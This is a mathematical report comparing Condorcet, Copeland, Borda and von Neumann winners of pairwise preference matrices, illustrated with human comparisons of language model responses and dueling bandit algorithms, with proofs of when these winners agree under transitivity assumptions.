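# When Condorcet, Copeland, Borda and von Neumann Winners Coincide or Conflict

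## The four winners and the matrix they are computed from

Pairwise comparison is a way of choosing among options by judging them two at a time. Each judgment records only which of the two was preferred. Round-robin tournaments, taste tests and human comparisons of language model outputs for AI developers all produce this kind of data. The method is useful when people find it easier to pick the better of two things than to score either one. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2018) note in *Copeland Dueling Bandits* that any number people gave in such cases would be arbitrary.

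Unlike a set of grades, a table of head-to-head results among three or more options may have no clear best option, because one option can win most of its contests narrowly while a rival loses one and wins the others by wide margins. Voting theorists and computer scientists have proposed many definitions of the best option in such a table. Four recur: the Condorcet winner, the Copeland winner, the Borda winner and the von Neumann winner. All four are computed from the same table and often coincide, but they can differ.

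### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose a language model produces three responses to a prompt, and an annotator reads two of them side by side and picks the better one. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes such comparisons as the typical form of the data behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to steer language models towards outputs that people prefer. Many annotators judge each of the three pairs. Response 1 wins 2/3 of its comparisons with response 2 and 0.8 of those with response 3, and response 2 wins 2/3 of its comparisons with response 3.

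| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.8 |
| Response 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Response 3 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

This table is the preference matrix. Its entry $p_{ij}$ is the probability that option $i$ beats option $j$ in one comparison. One of the two has to win, so $p_{ij} + p_{ji} = 1$ and the upper half of the table determines the lower half. The diagonal entries are 1/2 by convention. A pool of $K$ options therefore has $K(K-1)/2$ probabilities to measure, or 3 for three options and 45 for ten.

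Much of the mathematics is easier with margins. The margin of $i$ over $j$ is

$$m_{ij} = 2p_{ij} - 1,$$

which runs from −1, when $i$ always loses to $j$, to +1, when $i$ always wins. In the example $m_{12} = 1/3$, $m_{13} = 0.6$ and $m_{23} = 1/3$. Swapping the two options flips the sign, so $m_{ij} = -m_{ji}$. Usage varies here: Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, give the name "preference matrix" to the table of margins, so a 0 in their tables corresponds to a 1/2 in a table of probabilities.

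The candidate pool is the set of options being compared, which can be responses or something else. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) applies the same methods to whole AI models, and Dudík and colleagues consider competing rankings of web search results. The definitions are the same in every case.

### Noise or disagreement

A win probability of 2/3 can describe two different situations. All annotators may have the same noisy preference, so that each would pick response 1 over response 2 about 67 times in 100 if they didn't remember their earlier choices. Or each annotator may be consistent, with two thirds always picking response 1 and the rest always picking response 2.

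*Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on calibrating automated judges, covers both cases with one formula. Each annotator $h$ has a personal probability $p^{h}_{ij}$ of preferring $i$ to $j$, and the matrix entry is the population average of these probabilities. If every personal probability is 0 or 1, the average is the share of people who prefer $i$. Real populations presumably mix the two cases. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats $p_{ij}$ as the preference of the whole population and a single label as a random draw from it, and adds that developers of reward models have mostly relied on this assumption without noticing it.

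If each annotator judges a pair only once, labels alone cannot distinguish the two readings. In the clearest example, from Halpern and colleagues, $p_{ij} = 1/2$ could mean that the population is indifferent between two responses or that it is split evenly into two camps with strong opposing views. Showing the same pair to the same people several times would distinguish these cases.

All four definitions depend only on the matrix, so the choice of reading affects what the winner means but not which option wins. (Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, call such procedures C2 rules. These rules do not use any other information from the annotators, such as how many of them would rank a response first.) If the disagreement is noise, the winner is an estimate of which response is better, and a skilled judge might get the same answer alone.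 If the disagreement is real, the winner is the outcome of a vote, and a third of the population may still dislike it however many labels are collected.

Under both readings, a developer has to estimate the matrix. With $n$ labels from independently sampled annotators, the observed win rate has variance $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})/n$. If the true value is 2/3, nine labels give a standard error of about 0.16, nearly the distance from 2/3 to 1/2, and a hundred labels reduce it to about 0.05. The definitions assume the true matrix is known, so in practice some disagreements between winners come from estimation error.

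### The four definitions

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option, where "beats" means winning with probability above 1/2:

$$p_{ij} > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } j \neq i.$$

There can be at most one Condorcet winner, since two options cannot both beat each other. There may be none, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every move loses to some other move. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows, for a probabilistic model of how people rank responses, that the chance of a Condorcet winner tends to zero as the number of responses grows and the number of labelers stays fixed.

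The Copeland score relaxes the demand for a clean sweep and counts victories:

$$C_i = \#\{\, j \neq i : p_{ij} > \tfrac{1}{2} \,\}.$$

A Copeland winner is an option with the highest score. A Condorcet winner has the maximum possible score, $K-1$, which no other option in the same matrix can reach.

For the Borda winner the quantity to maximise is the average win probability against the other options:

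$$B_i = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2(K-1)} \sum_{j \neq i} m_{ij}.$$

$B_i$ is the chance that option $i$ beats an opponent picked uniformly at random from the rest of the pool. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) also includes the comparison of an option with itself and divides by $K$, which changes the scores but never their order. Halpern and colleagues instead draw the opponent from the distribution that produced the candidates, which can change the order because common kinds of response then count for more.

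The von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over the options. It gives option $i$ a weight $w_i \geq 0$, the weights sum to 1, and

$$\sum_{i} w_i\, m_{ij} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every } j.$$

An option drawn at random according to the weights has at least an even chance of winning against any opponent $j$. The same holds if the opponent is also drawn at random, because an average of non-negative numbers is non-negative. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* states this for AI models, where no single model or mixture of models can beat the winning mixture in expectation. The options with positive weight are called the support. If the support contains only one option, the von Neumann winner is that option; otherwise, acting on it means drawing an option according to the weights, which may seem odd to someone who has to ship a single answer.

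### Why a von Neumann winner always exists

It is not obvious from the definition that suitable weights exist for every matrix. The proof that they do treats the margins as payoffs in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The row player chooses an option $i$ and the column player chooses an option $j$, both in secret, and the column player then pays the row player $m_{ij}$ (a negative payment goes the other way). Both players may choose at random.

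By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, every finite game of this kind has a value $v$. The row player has a distribution over options that guarantees an average payoff of at least $v$ whatever the column player does, and the column player has one that holds the average payoff to at most $v$. Because $m_{ij} = -m_{ji}$, swapping the players' roles leaves the margin game unchanged but turns its value from $v$ into $-v$, so $v = 0$. The row player therefore has a distribution whose average payoff is at least 0 against every option $j$, which is the von Neumann condition.

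Dudík and colleagues state that the von Neumann winners of a matrix are exactly the strategies that give the row player the best guaranteed payoff in its margin game. Finding one is a linear programming problem with one inequality for each option, and it can be solved in polynomial time. The argument requires no assumptions about the annotators or about how the margins relate to one another.

### One matrix on which all four agree

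The table of three responses is an easy case, and the winners can be worked out by hand.

| | Options it beats | Copeland score | Borda score | Von Neumann weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.733 | 1 |
| Response 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Response 3 | none | 0 | 0.267 | 0 |

Response 1 wins against response 2 with probability 2/3 and against response 3 with probability 0.8. Both numbers exceed 1/2, so it is the Condorcet winner, and its two victories make it the Copeland winner. Its Borda score is $(2/3 + 0.8)/2 = 0.733$. Response 2 scores $(1/3 + 2/3)/2 = 0.5$ and response 3 scores $(0.2 + 1/3)/2 = 0.267$. (Borda scores of this kind always average 1/2 over the pool, which is a quick check on the arithmetic.)

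The von Neumann winner puts all the weight on response 1. Its weighted margins against responses 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1/3 and 0.6, and the condition holds because none of them is negative. No other distribution meets the condition, because if responses 2 and 3 have weights $w_2$ and $w_3$, the weighted margin against response 1 is $-w_2/3 - 0.6\,w_3$, which is negative unless both weights are zero.

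The agreement holds under some changes to the numbers. If $p_{13}$ drops from 0.8 to 0.51, response 1 barely beats response 3. The Copeland scores stay at 2, 1 and 0, because they depend only on the direction of each majority. The Borda scores become 0.588, 0.5 and 0.412, so the order stays the same, but response 1's lead over response 2 shrinks from 0.233 to 0.088. The von Neumann weights do not change here, although the size of the margins does affect them on matrices where no option beats all the others.

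| Winner | Exists for every matrix | Can there be more than one? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | No | No | Direction of each majority |
| Copeland | Yes | Yes, and easily, since scores are whole numbers | Direction of each majority |
| Borda | Yes | Yes, if two averages are exactly equal | Size of each majority |
| Von Neumann | Yes | Yes, but only for special matrices | Size of each majority |

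Copeland and Borda winners always exist because a finite list of scores has a maximum. There can be several von Neumann winners when some margins cancel exactly. The smallest case is two options with $p_{12} = 1/2$, where every split of the weight between them satisfies the condition. Any mixture of two von Neumann winners is also a von Neumann winner. Halpern and colleagues note that a typical matrix has only one.

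### Ties at exactly one half

A tie can occur in a single comparison or in the final scores. When an annotator finds two responses equally good, the usual treatment, described by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, credits each response with half a win. This is equivalent in expectation to tossing a coin, and it preserves $p_{ij} + p_{ji} = 1$. When two options share the top Copeland or Borda score, both are winners.

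In this report, option $i$ ties with option $j$ when $p_{ij} = 1/2$, and a tie is not a victory. A single tie therefore prevents an option from being a Condorcet winner, even if it beats every other option, and a tie adds nothing to the Copeland score. Zoghi and colleagues define the score in the same way, but they assume for their theorems that there are no ties. They defend the assumption for search engines, whose ranking systems are so complex that two of them are unlikely to be indistinguishable. The assumption is harder to defend for small samples of labels. If four annotators judge a pair whose true win probability is 0.6, they split two to two about 35% of the time.

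Dudík and colleagues list three reasonable Copeland scores for matrices with ties: count the wins, count the wins and ties together, or subtract the losses from the wins. The choice can change the winner. For example, if A beats B and ties with C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D, then B wins under the first score, A wins under the second, and A and B tie under the third.

| | Wins | Wins plus ties | Wins minus losses |
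|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −2 |

B wins on the first count, A wins on the second, and they share the lead on the third. Counting a tie as half a win always gives the same order as wins minus losses. Computing the Borda and von Neumann winners requires no rule for ties, because a margin of 0 enters their sums like any other number.

### Where the names come from

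All four ideas grew out of the theory of elections. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet studied majorities between pairs of candidates, and a candidate who wins all of these contests is now called a Condorcet winner. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed his rule in the same century, though others had the idea before him (Halpern and colleagues say he "(re)introduced" it). Each voter ranks the $K$ candidates, and a candidate receives $K-1$ points for a first place, $K-2$ for a second, and so on down to 0. A candidate's points from one ballot equal the number of rivals ranked below, so the total over all ballots counts the candidate's pairwise victories. Dividing this total by the number of voters times $K-1$ gives the average of $p_{ij}$ in the formula for $B_i$. Copeland's method of counting majority victories dates from 1951.

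Voting theorists first knew the von Neumann winner as maximal lotteries. Germain Kreweras introduced it in 1965, Peter Fishburn developed its theory in 1984, and later writers rediscovered it independently. One group of voting researchers called it the "game theory method". Dudík and colleagues arrived at it from machine learning in 2015 and named it after von Neumann because of the game behind it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for training language models, uses the older name and counts votes, so each margin is the number of people who prefer $i$ to $j$ minus the number who prefer $j$ to $i$. If everyone judges every pair, using counts instead of fractions multiplies all margins by the same number and leaves the winning distribution unchanged. If some pairs have more votes than others, the winning distribution can change,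 so fractions are safer.

Dudík and colleagues were working on dueling bandits, a family of algorithms that learn from pairwise comparisons. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must learn which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") is best while playing them. A dueling bandit algorithm picks two options in each round and observes only which one won. The preference matrix is unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate the parts that matter from as few comparisons as possible. Designers usually measure such an algorithm by its regret, the total loss from picking options other than the best. One common formula for the regret of a round takes the best option's probability of beating each chosen option, subtracts 1/2, and averages the two results. In the example, comparing responses 2 and 3 adds $(0.167 + 0.3)/2 = 0.233$ to the regret, and comparing response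 1 with itself adds nothing.

That formula requires a definition of the best option. Most of the early algorithms used the Condorcet winner and assumed that one existed. Zoghi and colleagues warn that such an algorithm may reach no decision, even after many comparisons, if the matrix has no Condorcet winner, so they chose the Copeland winner as their target.

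## When one option beats every other

In the table of three responses, response 1 was the Condorcet, Copeland, von Neumann and Borda winner. Short proofs show that a Condorcet winner is always the Copeland and von Neumann winner too. In some matrices, though, the Borda winner is a different option, which has the best average but loses to the Condorcet winner head to head. Researchers have argued over which of the two should win.

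### Why Copeland and von Neumann agree with Condorcet

Let $c$ be the Condorcet winner in a pool of $K$ options. It has the maximum Copeland score, $K-1$. Every other option loses to $c$ and so scores lower, which makes $c$ the only Copeland winner.

For the von Neumann winner, consider the distribution that puts probability 1 on $c$. Its weighted margin against a rival $j$ is just $m_{cj}$, which is positive, and against $c$ itself it is 0. The von Neumann condition holds. Any other distribution $w$ gives some weight to options other than $c$, and its weighted margin against $c$ is

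$$\sum_{i} w_i\, m_{ic} = -\sum_{i \neq c} w_i\, m_{ci}.$$

Every $m_{ci}$ on the right is positive and at least one weight is too, so the total is negative. The mixture therefore loses to $c$ and cannot be a von Neumann winner. Dudík and colleagues also note that a Condorcet winner, where one exists, is the unique von Neumann winner.

The formula also gives the loss from mixing. Suppose a lottery picks $c$ with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks an option that $c$ beats with probability 0.8. Its margin against $c$ is $-0.1 \times 0.6 = -0.06$, so it wins 47% of its comparisons with $c$. If $c$ beats every other option only narrowly, mixing lowers the margin very little, but the von Neumann winner still puts all its weight on $c$.

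The converse requires a matrix without ties. If a von Neumann winner puts probability 1 on some option $a$, then $m_{aj} \geq 0$ for every $j$. Without ties, these margins are all positive for $j \neq a$, so $a$ is the Condorcet winner. So in a matrix without ties, a Condorcet winner exists exactly when a von Neumann winner puts probability 1 on a single option.

An option has a Copeland score of $K-1$ exactly when it is a Condorcet winner. Being the only Copeland winner is a weaker property. In one example with five options, A beats B, C and D but loses to E. B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B. E beats B but loses to C and D. A has three victories, C, D and E have two each, and B has one, so A is the only Copeland winner even though it loses to E. Without ties, this cannot happen with fewer than five options.

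### When the best option only ties some rivals

Some papers use a looser definition. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) requires only that the Condorcet winner's probabilities be at least 1/2, which allows ties. We call such an option undefeated and reserve the name Condorcet winner for an option that wins every comparison outright.

Putting all the weight on an undefeated option $a$ still satisfies the von Neumann condition, but other distributions may satisfy it as well. For any distribution $w$ that does, the weighted margin against $a$, $-\sum_i w_i m_{ai}$, must be at least 0. No term $w_i m_{ai}$ is negative because $a$ is undefeated, so every term must be 0. Therefore $w$ can put weight only on $a$ and options that tie with $a$.

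If a pool contains a Condorcet winner and an exact copy of it, the two tie with each other and beat everything else. Both are Copeland winners, and every split of the weight between them is a von Neumann winner. The tie is harmless because the two options are identical.

In the four-option matrix from the discussion of ties, A is undefeated, but B is the Copeland winner when only victories count. Putting all the weight on A still gives a von Neumann winner. If the four victories have equal margins, any split between A and C that gives C at most half the weight is also a von Neumann winner, because A's victory over B makes up for C's loss to B. If a tie counts as a full victory, an undefeated option always has the highest Copeland score, though it may share that score with other options.

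### A Borda winner that loses head to head

Suppose 51% of people rank three options in the order A, B, C, and 49% rank them B, C, A. Only the first group prefers A to B and C, so $p_{AB} = p_{AC} = 0.51$. Everyone prefers B to C, so $p_{BC} = 1$.

| | against A | against B | against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.745 |
| C | 0.49 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.245 |

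A is the Condorcet winner, so by the proofs above it is also the only Copeland winner, and the von Neumann winner puts all its weight on A. But B has the highest Borda score by a wide margin.

The difference between two Borda scores splits into a direct part and an indirect part. For a Condorcet winner $c$ and a rival $i$,

$$B_c - B_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\Big[\,(2p_{ci} - 1) + \sum_{j \neq c,i} (p_{cj} - p_{ij})\Big].$$

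The term in round brackets is the direct part, the margin of $c$ over $i$. The sum is the indirect part, which compares how the two do against every other option. In the example, the direct part is 0.02 in A's favour, and the indirect part has only the term for C, $0.51 - 1 = -0.49$. Half of their total is −0.235, which is A's score of 0.51 minus B's score of 0.745. All of B's lead comes from comparisons with C, and A would win without C.

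By the same formula, an assumption that prevents the conflict must keep the sum from falling far enough below zero to cancel the direct margin. Akash and colleagues use the formula to prove that the Condorcet winner is always a Borda winner under strong stochastic transitivity, a condition covered in the next section.

The effect does not require a 51% majority. *Combinatorial Pure Exploration for Dueling Bandits* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2020) studies how to fill several positions from a set of candidates and gives an example with two positions. For the first position, one candidate beats each of two others with probability 0.55, and one of those two always beats the other. A team's chance of beating another team is the average of its chances in each position. The Condorcet winner among the teams has an average chance of winning of 0.615, while a team that loses to it has 0.64.

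### Limits on the disagreement

The Condorcet winner can't have the lowest Borda score. It beats each other option with probability above 1/2, so its Borda score is above 1/2. The average score across all options is exactly 1/2, because each pair contributes $p_{ij} + p_{ji} = 1$ to the total, so some other option must score below 1/2.

It can come second to last, as A does in the three-option example, and a larger pool doesn't help it. Take ten options: A, a bad option Z and eight others. Let 51% of people rank A first, then the eight in random order, then Z, and let 49% rank the eight in random order, then Z, then A. A beats everything with probability 0.51 and scores 0.51. The eight tie with one another, beat Z every time and lose narrowly to A, which gives each of them a score of 0.554. A finishes ninth, ahead of Z at 0.054. (Tiny changes to the probabilities break the ties among the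 eight without moving A.)

The same averaging argument shows that an option that loses to every other has a score below 1/2, so it is never the Borda winner. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet loser. Among the rules that award points for each position on a ballot, Borda's is the only one that never elects a Condorcet loser.

A Condorcet winner that wins by enough is also the Borda winner. Let $q$ be the smallest of its win probabilities. Its Borda score is at least $q$. A rival wins at most $1-q$ of its comparisons with the Condorcet winner and at best all of its comparisons with the remaining $K-2$ options, so its score is at most

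$$\frac{(1-q) + (K-2)}{K-1} = 1 - \frac{q}{K-1}.$$

The Condorcet winner is sure to come out ahead when $q > 1 - q/(K-1)$, which rearranges to

$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{K}.$$

The threshold $1 - 1/K$ cannot be lowered. If the Condorcet winner beats every other option with probability exactly $q$, and one rival beats all the remaining options with certainty, both options' Borda scores reach the limits used in the proof. They tie at $q = 1 - 1/K$, and the rival wins at any smaller $q$.

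Baharad and Nitzan (2003), in *The Borda rule, Condorcet consistency and Condorcet stability*, derive the same threshold for voters who each rank all the options. A voter who prefers $c$ to $b$ gives $c$ at least one more Borda point than $b$, while a voter who prefers $b$ gives it at most $K-1$ more points than $c$. If a share $x$ of voters prefers $c$, then $c$ finishes ahead of $b$ whenever $x > (1-x)(K-1)$, that is, $x > 1 - 1/K$. To show that no lower threshold suffices, they consider a majority that ranks $a$ first and $b$ second and a minority that ranks $b$ first and $a$ last. The 51/49 example is the three-option case of this profile.

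The threshold is strict in large pools because the proof allows for a rival that always beats every option except the winner. Human judgments are rarely that one-sided. If no option beats another with probability above some ceiling $u$, the term $K-2$ in the rival's score becomes $(K-2)u$, and the threshold falls to $(1 + (K-2)u)/K$.

| Options | Threshold for the Condorcet winner's smallest win | Same threshold if no win probability exceeds 0.8 | Limit on a rival's Borda lead over a Condorcet winner |
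|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.740 | 0.444 |
| 64 | 0.984 | 0.791 | 0.492 |

With 64 responses to a prompt, margins alone guarantee that the two winners agree only if the best response wins more than 98% of its comparisons with every other response. If win rates are capped at 0.8, it still has to beat every other response at nearly that rate. The bound is therefore of almost no practical use for pools of this size, and any expectation that the two winners agree has to come from some regularity in the matrix, such as transitivity. The last column shows how far a rival's score can exceed the Condorcet winner's. This lead approaches $(K-2)/(2(K-1))$ when the Condorcet winner barely wins its comparisons and the rival wins nearly all of its comparisons with the other options. The lead of 0.235 in the main example is close to the limit for three options.

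How badly the Borda winner can lose to the Condorcet winner in a direct comparison depends on whether the matrix comes from consistent rankings. If it does, the ballot-counting argument applies to each pair separately, and at most a $1 - 1/K$ share of people prefer any given option to the Borda winner. With $K = 5$ options, up to 80% of people may prefer the Condorcet winner to the Borda winner.

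Without consistent rankings, there is no such limit once the pool has five options. Let $c$ beat $b$ every time and beat each of the other three options with probability 0.51, and let $b$ beat those three every time. The Borda score of $c$ is $(1 + 3 \times 0.51)/4 = 0.633$ and that of $b$ is $3/4$, so the Borda winner $b$ never beats the Condorcet winner $c$. Annotators who judge different pairs by different criteria could produce this matrix, but a population of consistent rankers could not, because anyone who ranks $c$ above $b$ and $b$ above the rest also ranks $c$ above the rest.

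### The case for Borda

Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, argue that the Borda winner is often the better choice. In their example, people compare t-shirt designs in pairs. One design beats each of the others with probability 0.51. Another beats the first with probability 0.49 and all the rest with probability 1. With three designs, this is the matrix of the 51/49 example; with ten, the two designs' Borda scores are 0.51 and 0.943. Jamieson and colleagues think the second design should clearly win, since it is only marginally worse than the first head to head and does far better against the other designs.

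Part of their argument is statistical. A small measurement error in an entry close to 1/2 can change the Condorcet winner but rarely changes the Borda winner. In the main example, with 100 independent labels for each pair, A leads both B and C in only about 29% of samples. B leads A in about 38% of samples and then looks like the Condorcet winner. In another 21%, A leads B but trails C, so there seems to be no Condorcet winner. Exact ties account for the rest. B is the Borda winner in more than 99.99% of samples. Separating 0.51 from 0.5 by two standard errors takes about 10,000 labels on that one pair.

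Jamieson and colleagues add that the best bounds known at the time on the number of comparisons needed to find a Condorcet winner grew at least with the square of the number of options. Borda scores are easier to measure, because comparing an option with a randomly drawn opponent gives an unbiased estimate of its score. When the top Borda score is well above the others, the number of comparisons needed to find it grows only in proportion to the number of options.

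None of this proves that B is the better design. Reliable measurement only helps if the method measures the right thing, and with enough labels the doubt about A's majority goes away while the Borda score still favours B. In the t-shirt example, B's lead depends entirely on C, which nobody ranks first and everybody ranks below B. If the company prints only one shirt, 51% of its customers would rather have A than B, and it is hard to see why a third design that no one wants should change the choice. Dudík and colleagues raise the related objection that adding identical copies of an option to the pool can change the Borda winner, so the result depends partly on which other options happened to be included.

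### The case for Condorcet

Zoghi and colleagues disagree. When a Condorcet winner exists, they write, "there is good reason to insist on selecting it", because people prefer it to each of the other choices. They count it as an advantage of the Copeland and von Neumann winners that both reduce to the Condorcet winner, and note that the Borda winner does not. Cases like the five-option matrix above support their view most strongly, since few people would defend an option that loses to another in the pool every time the two are compared.

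The 51/49 example is a much harder case for them. Suppose the percentages are shares of people. If A wins, 51% get their first choice and 49% get their last. If B wins, 49% get their first choice and the other 51% get their second, so nobody gets their last. The vote between A and B doesn't reflect this difference because it counts each person once, however strong their preference. Baharad and Nitzan (2010) describe the general trade-off in *Condorcet vs. Borda in Light of a Dual Majoritarian Approach*. Rules that always follow a simple majority disregard the minority's preferences, and Borda's rule reduces this problem but erodes the majority principle.

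A defender of Condorcet can answer that ranks are a poor measure of strength. The 49% who put A last may regard all three options as nearly equal, while the 51% may find A far better than B. Pairwise choices don't record these differences. B is two places above A on the minority's ballots only because C is between them.

If the percentages instead describe noise in the judgments of similar people, comparisons with C count as evidence about quality, and they favour B, which always beats C while A barely does. But a single scale of quality can't explain the matrix. If A is at least as good as B, and B beats C every time, A should beat C nearly every time. Something other than quality affects the judgments of A against C, and until someone knows what it is, it is unclear how much weight those judgments deserve in a choice between A and B. Both camps could agree that Borda treats results against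 a third option as relevant to the choice between two, while Condorcet ignores them whenever one option beats all the others.

Borda also has an advantage when data from several groups are combined. If B has the highest Borda score among annotators in each of two countries, it has the highest score in the pooled population, because every option's pooled score is the same weighted average of its scores in the two countries. Voting theorists have known since 1978 that no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can guarantee that an option winning in every group also wins in the pooled population. Such a rule can fail only when at least one group has no Condorcet winner, because if A beats every rival in both countries, it also beats them in the pooled population.

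Akash and colleagues repeat both of the 2015 arguments for Borda, that it is robust to estimation error and that it better reflects preferences, and they call it the more robust benchmark when transitivity is not guaranteed. They still design one algorithm for each target. An older compromise by the economist Duncan Black elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Black's rule picks A in the 51/49 example, but it has the weakness that Jamieson and colleagues criticize, since a shift of two percentage points in the vote between A and B makes B the winner.

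## Transitivity assumptions under which all four winners agree

In the 51/49 example, A beats B, but B has the highest Borda score because it does far better than A against C. Assumptions about how the entries of a preference matrix relate to one another can rule out this pattern. In a pool without ties, the six main assumptions run from the existence of a Condorcet winner to the Bradley–Terry model, and each implies the one before it. The Condorcet, Copeland and von Neumann winners agree under all six, but the Borda winner is guaranteed to agree with them only from the fourth, strong stochastic transitivity, onward.

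### A winner with anything below it

If an option beats every other, it is also the Copeland and von Neumann winner, as the last section proved. The results among the remaining options can follow any pattern. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026), which develops dueling bandit algorithms for pools with a Condorcet winner, points out that its assumptions allow cycles among the losers. Suppose A beats B, C and D with probability 0.9 each, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B with probability 0.7 each. No ranking of B, C and D fits these results, and without A the pool has no Condorcet winner.

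A is also the Borda winner here, with a score of 0.9 against 0.367 for each of the others, but the assumption doesn't guarantee this, as the 51/49 example shows.

### Weak stochastic transitivity

Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) extends the order to the whole pool. If $i$ beats or ties $j$, and $j$ beats or ties $k$, then $i$ beats or ties $k$:

$$p_{ij} \geq \tfrac12 \ \text{ and } \ p_{jk} \geq \tfrac12 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{ik} \geq \tfrac12 .$$

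The options then sort into tiers. Options in the same tier tie with one another and beat every option in the tiers below. Without ties, every tier holds a single option, and the pool has what Busa-Fekete and colleagues list as a "total order over arms" ("arms" are the options in bandit research). The Copeland scores are then $K-1, K-2, \ldots, 0$. Conversely, if the scores take all these values, the options are totally ordered, because the option with $K-1$ victories beats every other option, the next beats all the rest, and so on.

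In a total order the top option is the Condorcet winner, so the Copeland and von Neumann winners agree with it. If several options share the top tier, there is no Condorcet winner, but the Copeland and von Neumann winners still agree, because all members of the tier are Copeland winners and, by the earlier argument about undefeated options, the von Neumann winners are exactly the distributions over the tier. The four-option matrix from the discussion of ties, where the undefeated A lost the Copeland count to B, violates WST. Since C ties with A and A beats B, WST requires C to at least tie with B, but B beats C.

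Under WST, if options drop out of the pool, the highest-ranked remaining option is still a Condorcet winner, provided it has no ties. Without WST, a Condorcet winner may beat a set of options that form a cycle, and removing it can leave the pool with no Condorcet winner.

WST does not guarantee that the Borda winner agrees with the other three, because it restricts only the direction of each majority, not its size. The 51/49 example satisfies WST with the order A, B, C.

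### Moderate stochastic transitivity

Moderate stochastic transitivity (MST) adds a restriction on size. Under the premises of WST,

$$p_{ik} \geq \min(p_{ij},\, p_{jk}).$$

If each option in a chain beats or ties the next, repeating the step along the chain shows that the first option beats the last with at least the smallest probability between neighbours. So if every option in a ranking beats the next with probability 0.6 or more, the top option beats all others with probability 0.6 or more.

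In a variant of the table of three responses, response 1 beats response 2 with probability 2/3, response 2 beats response 3 with probability 2/3, and response 1 beats response 3 with probability 0.51. This matrix satisfies WST because the order is intact, but it violates MST because 0.51 is less than 2/3. All four winners still agree.

The four winners can disagree even under MST. The 51/49 example, where they do, satisfies MST because its smallest link is 0.51 and A beats C with probability 0.51. The ten-option example in which the Condorcet winner came ninth on Borda score also satisfies MST, as do matrices in which a rival's Borda lead is arbitrarily close to the largest possible. For the Borda winner, then, MST gives no better worst-case guarantee than the existence of a Condorcet winner alone.

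There is a natural way to get a matrix that satisfies MST and still divides the winners. Suppose every option has a true quality $s_i$ and judges perceive it with a normally distributed error, but the errors are larger for some options than for others. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation for option $i$ and the errors are independent,

$$p_{ij} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

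where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Such a matrix always satisfies MST. The numerators add up along a chain, and the denominator for $i$ and $k$ is at most the sum of the other two, so the fraction for $i$ and $k$ is at least the smaller of the fractions for the two links.

Now suppose A has quality 0.1 and an error standard deviation of 3, while B has quality 0, C has quality −1, and both have an error standard deviation of 0.5. A beats B with probability 0.513 and C with probability 0.641, and B beats C with probability 0.921. A has the highest quality and is the Condorcet winner, but B has a higher Borda score (0.704 versus 0.577) because judges' perceptions of A vary so much that A often loses to C, while B rarely does. Among responses to a prompt, A might be an unusual answer that some readers find brilliant and others consider a mistake.

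### Strong stochastic transitivity

Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) replaces the smaller of the two probabilities with the larger:

$$p_{ik} \geq \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk}).$$

The 51/49 example fails, since A would have to beat C every time, as B does. SST is enough to make all four winners agree, and the proof rests on one fact about the rows of the matrix. If $i$ beats or ties $j$, then $i$ does at least as well as $j$ against every opponent:

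$$p_{ij} \geq \tfrac12 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{ik} \geq p_{jk} \ \text{ for every } k.$$

Take a third option $k$ and consider where it stands.

- **$k$ is below both**, so $p_{jk} \geq 1/2$. SST applied to $i$, $j$, $k$ gives $p_{ik} \geq \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk}) \geq p_{jk}$.
- **$k$ is between them**, so $k$ beats $j$ but $i$ beats or ties $k$. Then $p_{ik} \geq 1/2 > p_{jk}$.
- **$k$ is above both**, so $k$ beats $i$, which beats or ties $j$. SST applied to $k$, $i$, $j$ gives $p_{kj} \geq \max(p_{ki}, p_{ij}) \geq p_{ki}$. Subtracting both sides from 1 turns this into $p_{jk} \leq p_{ik}$.

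These cases cover every $k$ other than $i$ and $j$, since either $j$ beats or ties $k$, or $k$ beats $j$ and loses to, ties or beats $i$. The claim reduces to $1/2 \geq p_{ji}$ when $k = i$ and to $p_{ij} \geq 1/2$ when $k = j$.

The Borda scores follow from the formula that splits their difference into a direct and an indirect part. Every term of the indirect part is now non-negative, so

$$B_i - B_j \geq \frac{m_{ij}}{K-1}.$$

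If $i$ beats $j$, $i$ has a strictly higher Borda score. The entire Borda order therefore matches the majority order, and the Condorcet winner comes first. In their proof, Akash and colleagues compare only the Condorcet winner with each rival, which is enough to show that it is also the Borda winner.

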